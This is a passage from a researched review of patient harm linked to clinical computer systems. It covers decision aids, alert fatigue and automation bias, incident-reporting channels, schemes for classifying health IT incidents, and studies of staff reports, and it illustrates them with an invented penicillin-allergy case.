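# Patient harm linked to clinical computer systems: what incident reports show about decision aids, and the debate over reporting and liability

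## Clinical computer systems and how care staff report harm

Hospitals and clinics use software to store patients' charts, send prescriptions to the pharmacy, warn of dangerous drug combinations and read scans, and more recently to draft notes and suggest diagnoses. This software and the machines it runs on are called health information technology, or health IT. *The need for a refined classification system and national incident reporting system* (Jabin, 2024) uses a definition that excludes anything built into an implant or medical equipment, such as the program inside a pacemaker. Health IT prevents some injuries and contributes to others. Much of the evidence about the injuries it contributes to comes from incident reports, which staff, manufacturers or patients file with a hospital or an authority to describe something that went wrong or could have.

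An invented case shows how a gap in a computer record can harm a patient and how staff might report it. A woman of 61 is admitted to hospital with pneumonia. A letter from her family doctor mentions a severe reaction to penicillin. A clerk scans the letter into her chart, but nobody enters the allergy in the field that the prescribing software checks. The doctor on duty orders amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. No warning appears, so the doctor assumes the order is safe, and a nurse gives the first dose. Within minutes the patient has hives and can hardly breathe. She is treated with adrenaline, spends a night in intensive care and goes home a week later. Before the shift ends, the nurse fills in the hospital's incident form, choosing "medication" from a list of categories. The nurse's four-line account says that the penicillin allergy was in the scanned letter but not in the allergy list,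 that no alert appeared, and that the patient reacted.

### The systems on the ward

The patient's chart is kept in an electronic health record (EHR), which usually also contains the tools for ordering and prescribing. The doctor used one of those tools, computerised order entry, in which the clinician enters a prescription or test directly and the software sends it to whoever will carry it out. *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), links the rapid spread of order entry in America to the HITECH Act of 2009, a federal law that promoted electronic records.

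The missing warning should have come from a decision aid, software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. People use the trade term, clinical decision support, loosely. The FDA (2026), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, notes that it can cover anything from alerts and reminders to documentation templates and reference material. Decision aids also arrive at their advice in different ways, which affects how they go wrong.

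The allergy alert follows a fixed rule, written by a person, that shows a warning if the drug belongs to a class on the patient's allergy list. Such rules can guard against doing the wrong thing, such as ordering an excessive dose, and against leaving something out. AHRQ's example of an omission is a joint replacement patient for whom nobody has ordered protection against blood clots. A fixed rule is easy to inspect, but it fails when it is out of date or when, as in the invented case, the fact it depends on is in the wrong place.

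A statistical score estimates the probability of some outcome for a patient. Researchers use the records of past patients to estimate how much each measurement (age, pulse, a blood result) contributes to the risk, then combine these weights in a formula. The hospital chooses the score at which staff get a warning. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will deteriorate but also interrupts staff more often about those who won't. Even a well-made score will be wrong about some patients, so one bad outcome does not mean that anything was faulty, and a nurse may reasonably wonder whether there is anything to report.

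Developers train machine-learning devices on many examples, such as mammograms with known diagnoses, and the software picks up patterns that separate one group from the other. Because nobody writes the rules it follows, a clinician who disagrees with a result usually can't check the reasoning behind it. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, point to a gap between how these products perform in early studies and in ordinary care, where patients and settings vary more.

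Some language-model tools, known as AI scribes, draft notes from what is said in a consultation. Others answer questions, and some offer advice while the patient is still in the room. The randomised study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (September 2026), for example, evaluated a voice-based tool that suggested diagnoses while doctors were still taking the history. The same request can produce different text each time, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce the output that misled someone.

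### What counts as harm, and what nearly does

An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by medical care rather than by the illness. It can happen without a mistake. AHRQ's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) describes a patient who had a stroke during an examination of the heart's arteries, even though doctors had good reason to do the examination and did it properly. The invented patient's reaction was also an adverse event, but it was preventable.

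Suppose instead that a pharmacist reads the scanned letter while checking the penicillin order and cancels the order. The fault is the same, but the result is a near miss, an error that someone catches before it can harm the patient. Or suppose that nobody orders penicillin, and a week later a clerk finds forty charts in which the allergy appears only in a scanned letter. Those charts are a hazard, a circumstance that could cause harm, whether or not it already has. Who was on duty may be all that determines if a fault causes harm, becomes a near miss or remains a hazard. For anyone trying to prevent the next injury, the forty charts are probably more useful than the one reaction.

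Published definitions differ on what counts as a near miss. If the patient swallows the amoxicillin and by luck nothing happens, the National Patient Safety Foundation's glossary (NPSF, 2010), which has almost exactly this example, treats the event as a near miss. AHRQ's standard reporting definitions, summarised in the Florida Hospital Association's *Common Formats*, reserve "near miss" for events that never reached the patient, so the same dose becomes an incident without harm. Two hospitals could therefore count the same event under different headings while both following a published definition.

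Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings, including important ones, after seeing too many unhelpful ones. If the clerk had typed the allergy into the right field, the doctor would have seen an alert, but might have dismissed it along with the others. According to AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), clinicians override the vast majority of order-entry warnings, even those about potentially severe harm. Most of the warnings are clinically unimportant, so overriding them is usually correct, which makes the habit hard to break. The primer describes a case in which a teenager in hospital received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to ignore the alerts.

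Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without enough checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both forms in 120 medical students, who worked through nine cases on a simulated prescribing system. The students missed the planted prescribing error in 49% of cases with no decision aid, and in 78% with an aid that failed to flag it. When the aid warned against a safe drug, they left the drug out 64% of the time, compared with 7% without an aid. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check.

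These were students, few of whom had any training in electronic prescribing, but experience seems to help only in part. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The experiment shows that even very experienced readers can be misled, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in real clinics, because the researchers invented the product and planted the errors.

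The same doctor can trust a computer system both too little and too much in one shift. Alert fatigue can lead the doctor to dismiss warnings, while automation bias can lead the doctor to feel reassured when no warning appears.

### Where the practice came from

*To Err Is Human* (2000), a report by an expert committee at the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, shaped much of today's incident reporting in health care. Its best-known estimate is that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The committee reached that range by applying the results of two studies to the 33.6 million admissions of 1997. A study in Colorado and Utah had found adverse events in 2.9% of hospital stays, and 6.6% of those events led to death; in New York the figures were 3.7% and 13.6%. Both studies attributed more than half of the events to preventable error, so the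 estimated death toll depends heavily on case-by-case judgements of what was preventable. AHRQ cautions that even well-trained reviewers agree only moderately on whether an adverse event occurred, and may then disagree about whether it was preventable.

The committee looked for a remedy in aviation, which handles accidents and lesser incidents separately. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while pilots and others can report lesser incidents voluntarily and in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator set up that system in 1976, but NASA took over running it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could punish them. By the late 1990s, according to the Institute of Medicine, the system was receiving over 30,000 reports a year on a budget of about $2 million. Its staff could warn the whole industry after a single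 report, but they could not make anybody act. They had been sending out warnings about problems with aircraft call signs for 23 years, and no agency had found a permanent solution.

The committee wanted the same division in medicine. Hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries to a nationwide scheme whose findings the public could see. Near misses and minor harm would go to voluntary systems, with legal protection for what people wrote. The argument for separate systems is that it would be hard for one scheme to provide both the openness needed to hold hospitals to account and the confidentiality that helps people speak candidly about mistakes they may have just made.

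In the same book, the Institute of Medicine urged hospitals to have doctors enter drug orders on screen, in the hope that computers would eliminate many medication errors. It cited a comparison in which serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. Its committee also noted that the system cannot warn a prescriber about an allergy nobody has entered, and that people learn to ignore alarms that are often wrong.

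### Where a report goes

The nurse's four-line report goes first to the hospital's own reporting system. US hospitals must have one, though filing is generally voluntary for staff, according to AHRQ's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019). Most of these systems are confidential but not anonymous. The hospital knows who wrote the report, and the writer is legally protected unless the case involves professional misconduct or a crime. A few specialised systems are fully anonymous. The next step depends on the kind of event and the hospital's choices.

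| Channel in the US | Who files | Voluntary or compulsory | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own system | Nurses, pharmacists, doctors, other staff | Voluntary for staff; the hospital must keep a system | Confidential, occasionally anonymous |
| Patient Safety Organization (PSO) | Hospitals and other providers | Voluntary | Federal law protects the material |
| State adverse-event programme | Hospitals, nursing homes, some other facilities | Compulsory in states that have such a programme | Varies by state; patients' names stay secret |
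| FDA's device database, MAUDE | Manufacturers, importers, health facilities; also clinicians and patients | Compulsory for the companies and facilities, voluntary for individuals | The public can search it |

A PSO is a body that collects providers' safety reports under legal confidentiality. The rules that created PSOs took effect in January 2009, and they let the hospital decide whether to work with a PSO, how much to send, and what the PSO may do with it. If the invented hospital has joined one, the nurse's report may be stored with similar reports from elsewhere, which together may suggest a design fault in what seemed like bad luck at one hospital.

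The state programmes are meant to hold hospitals accountable. When the Institute of Medicine interviewed officials in 13 states, it found that some states would release a hospital's name and others would not; Florida could publish only a statewide summary. Few of the states looked for trends across reports, mostly because they lacked money and usable detail. A near-fatal allergic reaction might well meet a state's definition of serious harm, and the hospital would then have to report it.

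Whether the FDA hears of the case depends on whether the software is legally a medical device, a question the nurse is unlikely to have considered. A 2016 law removed some decision aids from that category, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, so the compulsory duties of device makers do not apply to them. Image-reading software is still a device, because the first condition for exemption listed in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, is that the software must not analyse medical images. Kale and colleagues found that, as of 2024, AI products had no separate reporting route, and reports about them went through the ordinary device channels.

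Other countries organize reporting differently. The UK built a nationwide voluntary system for patient safety reports, the National Reporting and Learning System. The UK's device regulator publishes manufacturers' safety notices, which describe corrective action and are not incident reports. Australia's regulator has a searchable database much like MAUDE. In Sweden, each region has its own reporting software, and Jabin argues that this makes regions difficult to compare.

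None of these channels measures how often harm occurs. Doctors mostly do not use the voluntary ones, and AHRQ points out that reports capture only a fraction of events and don't show how many patients were at risk. Some hospitals welcome a rise in reports as a sign that staff feel free to speak, while others welcome a fall as a sign of fewer accidents. Making reporting mandatory does not solve the problem either. Colorado's mandatory programme received 17 reports in its first two years, most likely because of under-reporting, and more than 1,000 a decade later.

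Computer-related cases are also hard to find. England's health service receives around 50,000 reports a year under the heading "medical device/equipment", and Jabin doubts that anyone could practically sift out the health IT incidents, partly because the options on the form are almost all physical devices. The invented nurse accurately chose "medication", so a search of the hospital's reports for computer problems would miss the case unless somebody read the four lines underneath.

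## How computer-related harms are classified

Finer categories than "medication" would have shown the computer's part in the penicillin case. Researchers, regulators and health agencies have drawn up many sets of such categories, which differ mostly in how much a coder has to know about an incident. The nurse's four-line report is enough for a coder to record that no alert appeared, but somebody has to investigate before the coder can record why.

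### Categories drawn from staff reports

One widely used scheme is based on reports that staff had already written. In *An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents*, Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2010) took 99 computer-related incidents from a voluntary reporting database in one Australian state. They used a quarter of the incidents to look for "natural categories", meaning groupings drawn from the reports rather than from a theory of error. Two coders then independently sorted the rest, assigning more than one category to any incident that involved more than one problem.

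The team identified 32 types of problem and grouped most of them by where they occur in the flow of information through a computer. Input problems (31% of the total) arise during data entry, for example when a doctor picks the wrong drug from a list. Transfer problems (20%) arise when data move between systems, and output problems (20%) when the system displays or prints them. General technical problems (24%) include a system that is down or too slow to use.

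Magrabi and colleagues also divided the types into technical problems (55% of the total) and use problems (45%). Technical problems mostly delayed clinical tasks (70%), while use problems mostly forced staff to redo work (78%). Of the incidents whose consequences the researchers could judge, 38% had a noticeable effect but harmed no one, and 34% had no noticeable effect.

Categories derived from incident reports cover only the kinds of problems those reports describe. When the team examined reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database, they found software faults that did not fit their existing categories. *Using FDA reports to inform a classification* (Magrabi, Ong and colleagues, 2012) added four types, for software functions, system configuration, network configuration and connections to medical devices. In these reports, 96% of the problems were technical and 4% were use problems. Almost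 half of the 436 events were hazards, 11% involved harm to a patient, and four involved a death.

The difference between 55% and 96% probably reflects who wrote the reports. Manufacturers, who have to report to MAUDE, know much more about their own code than about what a nurse was doing at the time of the incident. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the software, rather than its user, is at fault.

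Warm and Edwards (2012), in *Classifying Health Information Technology patient safety related incidents*, applied the extended scheme to 149 incidents from Wales. They classed 77% as technical problems and 10% as use problems, and could not place the other 13%, most of which were telephone breakdowns. The technical share was high partly because they searched only incidents filed as IT or telecommunications failures. The two reviewers also had to decide where some categories ended. For example, they agreed to call a slow network a transfer problem if it stopped a finished entry from uploading, but not if it stopped a doctor from opening a record. Ten of their fifteen use problems were cases in which the system was running but would not let someone record or open a patient's details, which many people would call a fault in the system.

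By 2019 the scheme had a different layout. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *A health IT-related classification system* lists 24 categories under four headings: availability and infrastructure, use of the system, problems with the system itself, and transitions, such as a software update or a switch to paper during an outage. A coder could put the penicillin case under wrong entry, because nobody filled in the allergy field, or under poor fit with workflow, because the hospital's process for handling letters did not get the allergy into that field. According to the Commission, 10 of the 18 investigations examined in a 2017 literature review had used the Magrabi scheme, and the International Organization for Standardization based a technical specification for reporting on it.

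### Schemes that look for causes

Two American researchers started from a theory of how technology fits into an organisation. Sittig and Singh, in *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology* (2010), described eight dimensions of health IT:

- hardware and software
- clinical content, meaning the text, numbers and images in the system
- the interface, or whatever users see, touch or hear
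- people, from developers to patients
- workflow and communication
- the organisation's own policies and culture
- outside rules and regulations
- measurement and monitoring of what the system does

The dimensions depend on one another, and none ranks above the rest. In the penicillin case, the allergy was in the chart only as a scanned image (content), copying it across may have been nobody's job (workflow), and nobody was counting charts with the same gap (monitoring). An investigator who works through the model must consider all three problems before deciding that the clerk was at fault. The model is also useful before anything has gone wrong. The study protocol *Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)* describes a project to turn it into guides that hospitals can use to assess their own record systems.

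Sittig and Singh later sorted safety concerns into three classes. "Safe health IT" covers the technology itself, including whether data are available, intact and confidential. "Using health IT safely" covers correct use and ease of use. "Monitoring safety" covers using technology to find and reduce risks in care.

Wyatt, Benning and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a Taxonomy for Medication-Related Patient Safety Events*, tested these schemes at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They wanted a scheme for medication problems in children. One reviewer tried to classify 80 incident reports by staff and 140 requests to the IT help desk under each of four schemes. The fourth was a list of causes that combined five types of safety concern from Sittig's group with categories that the hospital's safety staff had proposed.

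| Scheme | Staff reports the reviewer could classify | Help-desk requests the reviewer could classify |
|---|---|---|
| Three safety classes | 86% | 99% |
| Eight dimensions | 86% | 100% |
| Magrabi's categories | 61% | 99% |
| Merged list of causes | 36% | 100% |

The hospital's safety committee chose the merged list, which had done worst on the staff reports. Its members thought the three classes were too vague to act on, since 92% of the help-desk requests fell under just one of them, "complete/correct use". They found Magrabi's categories too numerous and too focused on what had happened, when safety officers mainly want to know why it happened. The eight dimensions have a similar weakness, because "people" can mean the programmer, the nurse or the patient.

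The score of 36% was low more because of the reports than because of the list. Nurses can usually describe what went wrong but not why, whereas the help-desk records included IT staff's notes on the cause and the fix. Classifying incidents by cause therefore requires investigating each report, but most reports are never investigated.

After some practice and revision, Wyatt and a second reviewer classified a new batch independently. They agreed on 87.8% of the staff reports and 73.6% of the help-desk requests. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so researchers often also give a statistic called kappa:

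κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.688 for the staff reports and 0.556 for the help-desk requests. For the staff reports, the kappa and the observed 87.8% agreement together imply that chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement, so the 87.8% is less impressive than it sounds.

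The reviewers most often disagreed about whether a fault was an incorrect setup or a poor design choice. For example, software that rounds a newborn's dose to the nearest 0.1 mL is set up incorrectly if the designers meant 0.01 mL, but it reflects a poor design choice if they chose 0.1 mL deliberately. The records often did not include the designers' intentions, so the reviewers had to guess, and even after practice they disagreed on this distinction for 29 of 212 help-desk requests.

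A Finnish team, Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues (2021), reported much higher agreement in *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents*. They developed their scheme for advanced, fully paperless EHRs while a university hospital was replacing its old system. They started with eight categories based on Sittig and Singh's work and revised them over seven rounds into 13 main classes. Of the 427 incidents they classified, 22.5% were interface problems, which involve passing data between systems or between parts of one system, 17.1% were usability problems and 14.1% were documentation problems. Downtime accounted for only 1.9%.

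The reviewers disagreed on 10 of the 427 reports, an agreement rate of 97.7%. This figure is not corrected for chance, and it excludes another 74 reports that the team set aside, mostly because they contained too little information to classify. Counting those as disagreements would lower the rate to about 83%. One of the largest classes, with 20.8% of incidents, is "medication section". The researchers could tell that something in that part of the software had caused these incidents but could not find the root cause, so reviewers could agree on the class without knowing how to fix the problem.

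### Forms and codes for every kind of incident

Most hospitals and regulators classify health IT incidents using the same forms they use for falls, infections and broken pumps. The broadest of these schemes is the World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety (ICPS), in which a coder records the type of incident, how staff detected it, the outcome for the patient, the degree of harm, and what contributed to or limited the damage. *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (Jabin, 2026) describes such frameworks as deliberately generic. Coders can use the ICPS to compare incidents across countries, but it gives them little room to record how software failed.

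In the United States, PSOs can collect reports on AHRQ's standard forms, the Common Formats. A 2005 law authorised AHRQ to develop them, according to the *Health IT PSO Analysis Final Report* (2014) from ONC, the federal office that coordinates health IT. In October 2010 AHRQ added health IT to the form for devices and medical supplies. A later panel considered a separate module, because software fails in different ways from a catheter or a bed. According to the National Quality Forum's *Common Formats Expert Panel Comments Triaged to Panel* (2019), the panel decided against it because trial searches of patients' charts had found almost no health IT events. Panel members also noted that charts often omit such events, so a low count is poor evidence that they are rare.

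The Common Formats include a question about whether health IT was involved, and people often answer it incorrectly. Health Data Management's *Challenges Remain for Using Common Formats to Understand Adverse Events* reports that UHC, a consortium of American academic hospitals, compared the answers with a closer reading of each event. About 31% of the events marked as health IT-related were not, and more than 25% of the events that were related had not been marked. These errors partly cancel out in the total. Out of every 100 marked events, 69 would be genuine, and if those are less than three quarters of all genuine events, the true total is at least 92. A hospital could therefore count roughly the right number of health IT events and still be wrong about which ones they are. More than half of the marked events were also categorized as "other", which does not identify the clinical problem.

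Device regulators in different countries share a set of problem codes published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, used these codes to sort reports from MAUDE. A public table matching them to the FDA's own codes made this possible. The top level has 27 kinds of device problem, and a single code, A11, covers software, including both programs with human-written rules and AI systems. Regulators can use such codes to compare software faults with hardware faults such as a cracked casing or a flat battery, but the top level does not distinguish a software crash from a wrong dose calculation.

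### Following a fault to the patient

A fault's category doesn't show how close it came to hurting someone. Kim, Coiera and Magrabi reviewed 34 studies of health IT problems in 2017 and arranged the effects along an information value chain. PSNet's *Problems with health information technology and their effects on care delivery* (2018) describes this chain as running from the interaction with technology to the patient's outcome. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, another systematic review, sets out the steps in between. A clinician uses the system, retrieves information, makes a decision and starts a process of care, such as ordering a test or a drug, and the patient's condition may then change. Each step depends on the one before it, but completing one step doesn't guarantee the next.

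A fault harms a patient only if it alters the information someone receives, the altered information changes a decision, the decision changes the patient's care, and the changed care injures the patient. The chance of harm is therefore the product of the chances of each step following from the one before. If each chance were, hypothetically, one in two, one fault in sixteen would end in injury. In the penicillin case, all four steps occurred. If a pharmacist had cancelled the order, the decision would not have changed the patient's care.

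The chain also helps show where a safeguard might go. According to ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, the review found that use errors and poor interfaces kept clinicians from receiving information and led them to take wrong actions. ECRI also reports that health IT problems were associated with harm or death in 53% of the studies. This figure is a share of studies, many of which set out to examine incidents, so it is not a rate of harm. Wyatt and colleagues note that only 21% of the 34 studies contained any quantitative data.

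### One incident under five schemes

A failure in a heart intensive care unit shows how much the choice of scheme matters. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) describes the incident using a report from a national repository. On 18 January 2026, the unit's central monitoring system lost contact with its server twice, at around 11 am and 1 pm, and neither displayed nor stored patients' readings during those periods. Nobody noticed until 4 pm, when staff tried to look back at the recordings. A colleague with special training followed the restart instructions, but the command had no effect and then the screen froze. The IT department restarted the main computer. Investigators found no confirmed injury, although the readings that might have revealed one had not been stored.

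Jabin coded the report under the ICPS, Sittig and Singh's model and a descendant of the Magrabi scheme. Jabin also used two more general frameworks, SEIPS 2.0 and HFACS. SEIPS 2.0 models how people, tasks, tools and surroundings interact at work. HFACS, which comes from aviation, sorts the human and organisational causes of an accident into levels, from the front line up to management.

| Scheme | What Jabin's coding records | What the coding leaves out |
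|---|---|---|
| ICPS | Lost information, noticed late; no known harm, but potential for severe harm | Whether one patient or many were at risk |
| Magrabi's scheme, as later extended | Lost connection, failed restart, lost data, many patients affected | The degree of harm |
| Sittig and Singh's model | Faults or gaps in equipment, interface, procedures and monitoring; no backup system | Which of these mattered most |
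| SEIPS 2.0 | Interrupted monitoring; staff acted properly but depended on the IT department | Whether one patient or many were at risk |
| HFACS | No error at the front line; weak oversight and no backup system | The outcome for patients |

A hospital that used only the ICPS would file the event as a documentation problem without harm, and the people who buy its servers might never hear about it. The Magrabi scheme shows the technical fault, including the failed restart, which needs a separate repair. HFACS is the most useful of the five for a manager inclined to blame the person who couldn't restart the system.

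Jabin finds that all five codings point to the system and the organisation rather than the staff. This is weaker support than five independent opinions, because a single author applied every scheme to the same short account, which already included the investigators' view that the missing alerts had delayed detection. The account does not explain why the server connection failed, so the codings don't either. The event also may not belong under health IT. Jabin selected it partly because it involved a medical device with embedded software, but the definition in Jabin's 2024 paper excludes software built into medical equipment.

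The extended Magrabi scheme codes the late discovery as a "use/human" contributing factor. Yet the system had no alert for a lost connection, and Jabin judged that the staff had acted appropriately. The coding therefore counts a gap in the design as a user factor, which is awkward for the conclusion drawn from it.

### Whether categories distort what happened

In *Understanding the Limits*, published four months after the heart-unit report, Jabin argues that such problems come from classification itself and that a better list of categories would not fix them. In the paper's example, the software lets a doctor's drug order through twice, and someone spots the duplicate before the patient gets it. Depending on the scheme, a coder could call this a medication error, a user error, a workflow issue or a software design fault. Each label is defensible but identifies only one factor, although the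 screen, the routine and the doctor together produced the duplicate.

Jabin thinks classification tends to lose three other things. A category describes the incident as it was when someone noticed it and leaves out the months of workarounds that led up to it. If the same setting produces duplicate orders on six wards, the database will show six incidents rather than one fault. And once a form offers "use error" as a category, coders will keep choosing it for actions that the design made likely, until the hospital blames careless staff and responds with more training. Adding categories, in Jabin's view, only changes where these losses occur, and language models that sort reports automatically would repeat them faster.

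This is an argument, not a study, and parts of it seem to prove less than Jabin wants. A coder can use more than one label. Magrabi and colleagues recorded 117 problems in their 99 incidents, and the heart-unit coding included the fact that many patients were affected. A database can also link reports that share a cause. Jabin accepts that links and written accounts help but maintains that some loss will remain, which is surely true of any summary. The worry about use error has better support. The Welsh reviewers filed ten cases of software refusing an entry under human-computer interaction, and the heart-unit coding treated a missing alert similarly. Wyatt and colleagues say "use error" rather than "user error" because the latter implies that the person is wholly to blame even when the design is poor. The change of wording may help a little, but the coder still has to attribute the problem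 to either the person or the software.

Jabin still calls categories indispensable for surveillance and governance. The plainest reason to keep them is that they let hospitals count incidents by type. AHRQ notes that structured data can be added up across hospitals and written accounts cannot, although people need the accounts to understand any one event. At the Finnish hospital, EHR-related reports rose from 82 in the six months before the new system arrived to 501 in the six months after. Some of that rise may be extra reporting, and Palojoki and colleagues treat the figure as only indicative. But without a category for EHR incidents, the hospital would have seen only that reports of all kinds had risen by 58%.

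A shared set of categories also lets researchers compare reports from different sources. Wyatt and colleagues found that incorrect setup accounted for 63% of help-desk requests but only 8% of staff reports, whereas usability problems were more common in the staff reports (37% against 20%). A hospital that read only its incident reports would have badly underestimated how often its software was wrongly configured. Shared categories are also needed to track change over time. Macquarie University's *Research to improve IT systems in healthcare* lists tracking changes in the causes of IT-related harm in Australia among the aims of the Magrabi scheme.

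Categories also help a report reach someone who can fix the fault. An IT department can correct a wrong setting, but a poor design choice may have to go back to a committee or to the company that sells the software, and a gap in training is a matter for someone else. The coder doesn't need to know all the causes, only enough to decide who should receive the report. Wyatt and colleagues suggest having a small group of trained staff do the coding, because extra questions on the form might discourage people from reporting at all. If the nurse's report in the invented example were filed under "medication", it would probably go to the pharmacy, where nobody can change how the hospital handles scanned letters.

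## What reports by hospital and clinic staff show

In the four-line report about the penicillin reaction, the nurse never mentions a computer. Researchers who study staff reports have to find such cases in databases full of falls, infections and broken equipment, and the number they find depends heavily on how they search.

### How researchers find the computer cases

The Australian study that produced Magrabi's categories began with 42,616 incidents that staff in one state had reported between 2003 and 2005. A search returned 123 of them, and Magrabi and colleagues kept 99 (about 0.2% of the total) after removing duplicates and unrelated incidents.

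For *The effects and preventability of 2627 patient safety incidents* (2019), researchers searched ten years of reports from England and Wales for the words "computer", "system", "workstation" and "network". They also checked the neighbouring words, since "system" could refer to the nervous system. They found 2,627 failures of health IT. Of the 2,557 whose harm they could assess, 82% caused no harm, 331 caused low harm, 102 moderate harm and 14 severe harm, and four contributed to a patient's death. Two reviewers judged three quarters of the failures preventable. The search would have missed the penicillin report, which contains none of the four words, and any report saying only that a screen froze.

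In *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm* (2018), Jessica Howe and colleagues at MedStar Health, an American hospital group, examined 1.735 million reports from 2013 to 2016. Most came from Pennsylvania, and the rest from a health system elsewhere in the mid-Atlantic region. The team found 1,956 reports (0.11%) of possible harm that named one of the five largest electronic health record (EHR) vendors or its product. Two usability experts then read these, according to HealthDay (2018), and kept the ones that explicitly linked the possible harm to the EHR's design or ease of use. That left 557 reports, or 0.03% of the total.

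Of the 557 reports, 80 described temporary harm, seven described harm that may have been permanent, and two described events that may have been fatal, according to WBUR's *Design Flaws In Electronic Health Records Can Harm Patients, Study Finds*. The most common types of problem were data entry (27%), alerts (22%) and the exchange of data between systems (18%), according to ECRI's *EHR Usability May Contribute to Patient Harm; Further Research Warranted*.

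A company name is a precise search term, but a nurse has little reason to write one when the whole hospital uses the same record system and colleagues will understand "the system." The rule also excludes every hospital that uses a smaller vendor or built its own software. Even a report that names the right company is excluded at the second step if the writer describes what happened without blaming the design.

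In April 2015 Pennsylvania added a question to its reporting form: "Did Health IT cause or contribute to this event?" Lawes and Grissinger (2017), in *Medication Errors Attributed to Health Information Technology*, counted the medication errors for which the answer was yes. There were 274 in the second quarter of 2015 and 397 in the fourth, a rise of 45%. The software is unlikely to have become that much worse in six months, so most of the rise probably came from hospitals getting used to the question. There were 889 such errors in the first half of 2016.

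Howe's search found 1,956 reports in four years, covering every kind of event and an additional health system. The two counts measure somewhat different things, since Lawes and Grissinger's 889 reports include errors that never reached a patient and errors involving pharmacy software. Only eight of the 889 (0.9%) harmed anyone, but 615 reached a patient, in half a year and from medication errors alone. Lawes and Grissinger also noticed that reporters often left out the make or model of the system and assumed that readers would know the technology, so a search for vendor names cannot find those reports.

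### Why 0.2% is not a rate of harm

The Australian 0.2% and Howe's 0.11% are shares of reports, so neither can be read as the chance that a computer will hurt a patient. Reports capture only some of the injuries and don't show how many patients were at risk. If a hospital's campaign to report falls doubles the number of fall reports, the share involving computers drops, although nothing about the computers has changed.

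The share is also unreliable as a guide to how large a part computers play in all incidents, because staff may be less likely to report a computer problem, or to recognise it as one. Suppose that 2% of all incidents in a hospital involve the computer, and that staff report and label these only a tenth as often as they report everything else. The share in the database will then be

(0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 98) ≈ 0.2%

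These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. In this example, a tenfold difference in reporting would be enough to turn 2% into the Australian figure.

The share of reports related to computer systems is much larger in studies that start from medication errors. For *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017), two pharmacists independently read 2,522 medication error reports from six American sites. They judged 1,308 (51.9%) to be related to computerised order entry. Order entry had helped to cause 171 of these errors. It had not directly caused the other 1,137, but a better system could have prevented them.

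The second group is broadly defined. In *Computerized Prescriber Order Entry Medication Safety (CPOEMS)*, the white paper from the same project, Schiff, Wright and colleagues include cases where no alert warned the prescriber and cases where the pharmacy did not know that a doctor had stopped a drug. Many such errors could also have happened with paper prescriptions. The 171 reports, 7% of the reports, are therefore probably a better guide to the danger computers add, while the 1,137 are more useful for deciding what to build next.

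*Exploring the Use of Persuasive System Design Principles* summarises work by Adams and colleagues, who also read reports by hand. They found medication errors associated with IT in 1,508 of the 2,700 reports, and usability issues in 97% of those errors.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magrabi and colleagues, Australia | Computer-related incidents | All incidents in the database | 0.2% |
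| Howe and colleagues | Possible harm, major EHR vendor or product named | All safety reports | 0.11% |
| Howe and colleagues | The same, with usability explicitly implicated | All safety reports | 0.03% |
| *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* | Order entry helped cause the error | Medication error reports | 7% |
| *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* | Order entry helped cause it or could have prevented it | Medication error reports | 52% |
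| Adams and colleagues | Medication errors associated with IT | Reports read by hand | 56% |

Raj Ratwani, the Howe study's senior author, declined to give a number when WBUR asked how many patients such problems harm nationwide. The data came mainly from one state and covered five vendors, and staff leave many events unreported. Ratwani thought the reports were "the tip of the iceberg", but added that clinicians often catch these errors before they do damage. Even a full count of the faults would therefore not show how many patients were injured.

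The quality of the reports also limits what can be learned from them. The two pharmacists could assign a cause in only 403 of their 1,308 order-entry cases (31%). At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, Schiff and colleagues checked 986 reports that staff had filed as ordering or prescribing errors and found that 345 were unrelated to order entry. Often the mistake had occurred at another stage, such as when a nurse typed the wrong number into a pump.

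### The caseload of England's IT safety team

England had a different source of reports in its national programme for IT, a government scheme to computerise the health service. Before the programme's major installations, Mark Bolt, a risk specialist, studied how it handled safety and concluded that it lacked a structured, proactive approach. The agency in charge then asked the National Patient Safety Agency for help, and Maureen Baker became its national lead for clinical safety, according to Digital Health's *CfH says patient safety work has progressed*.

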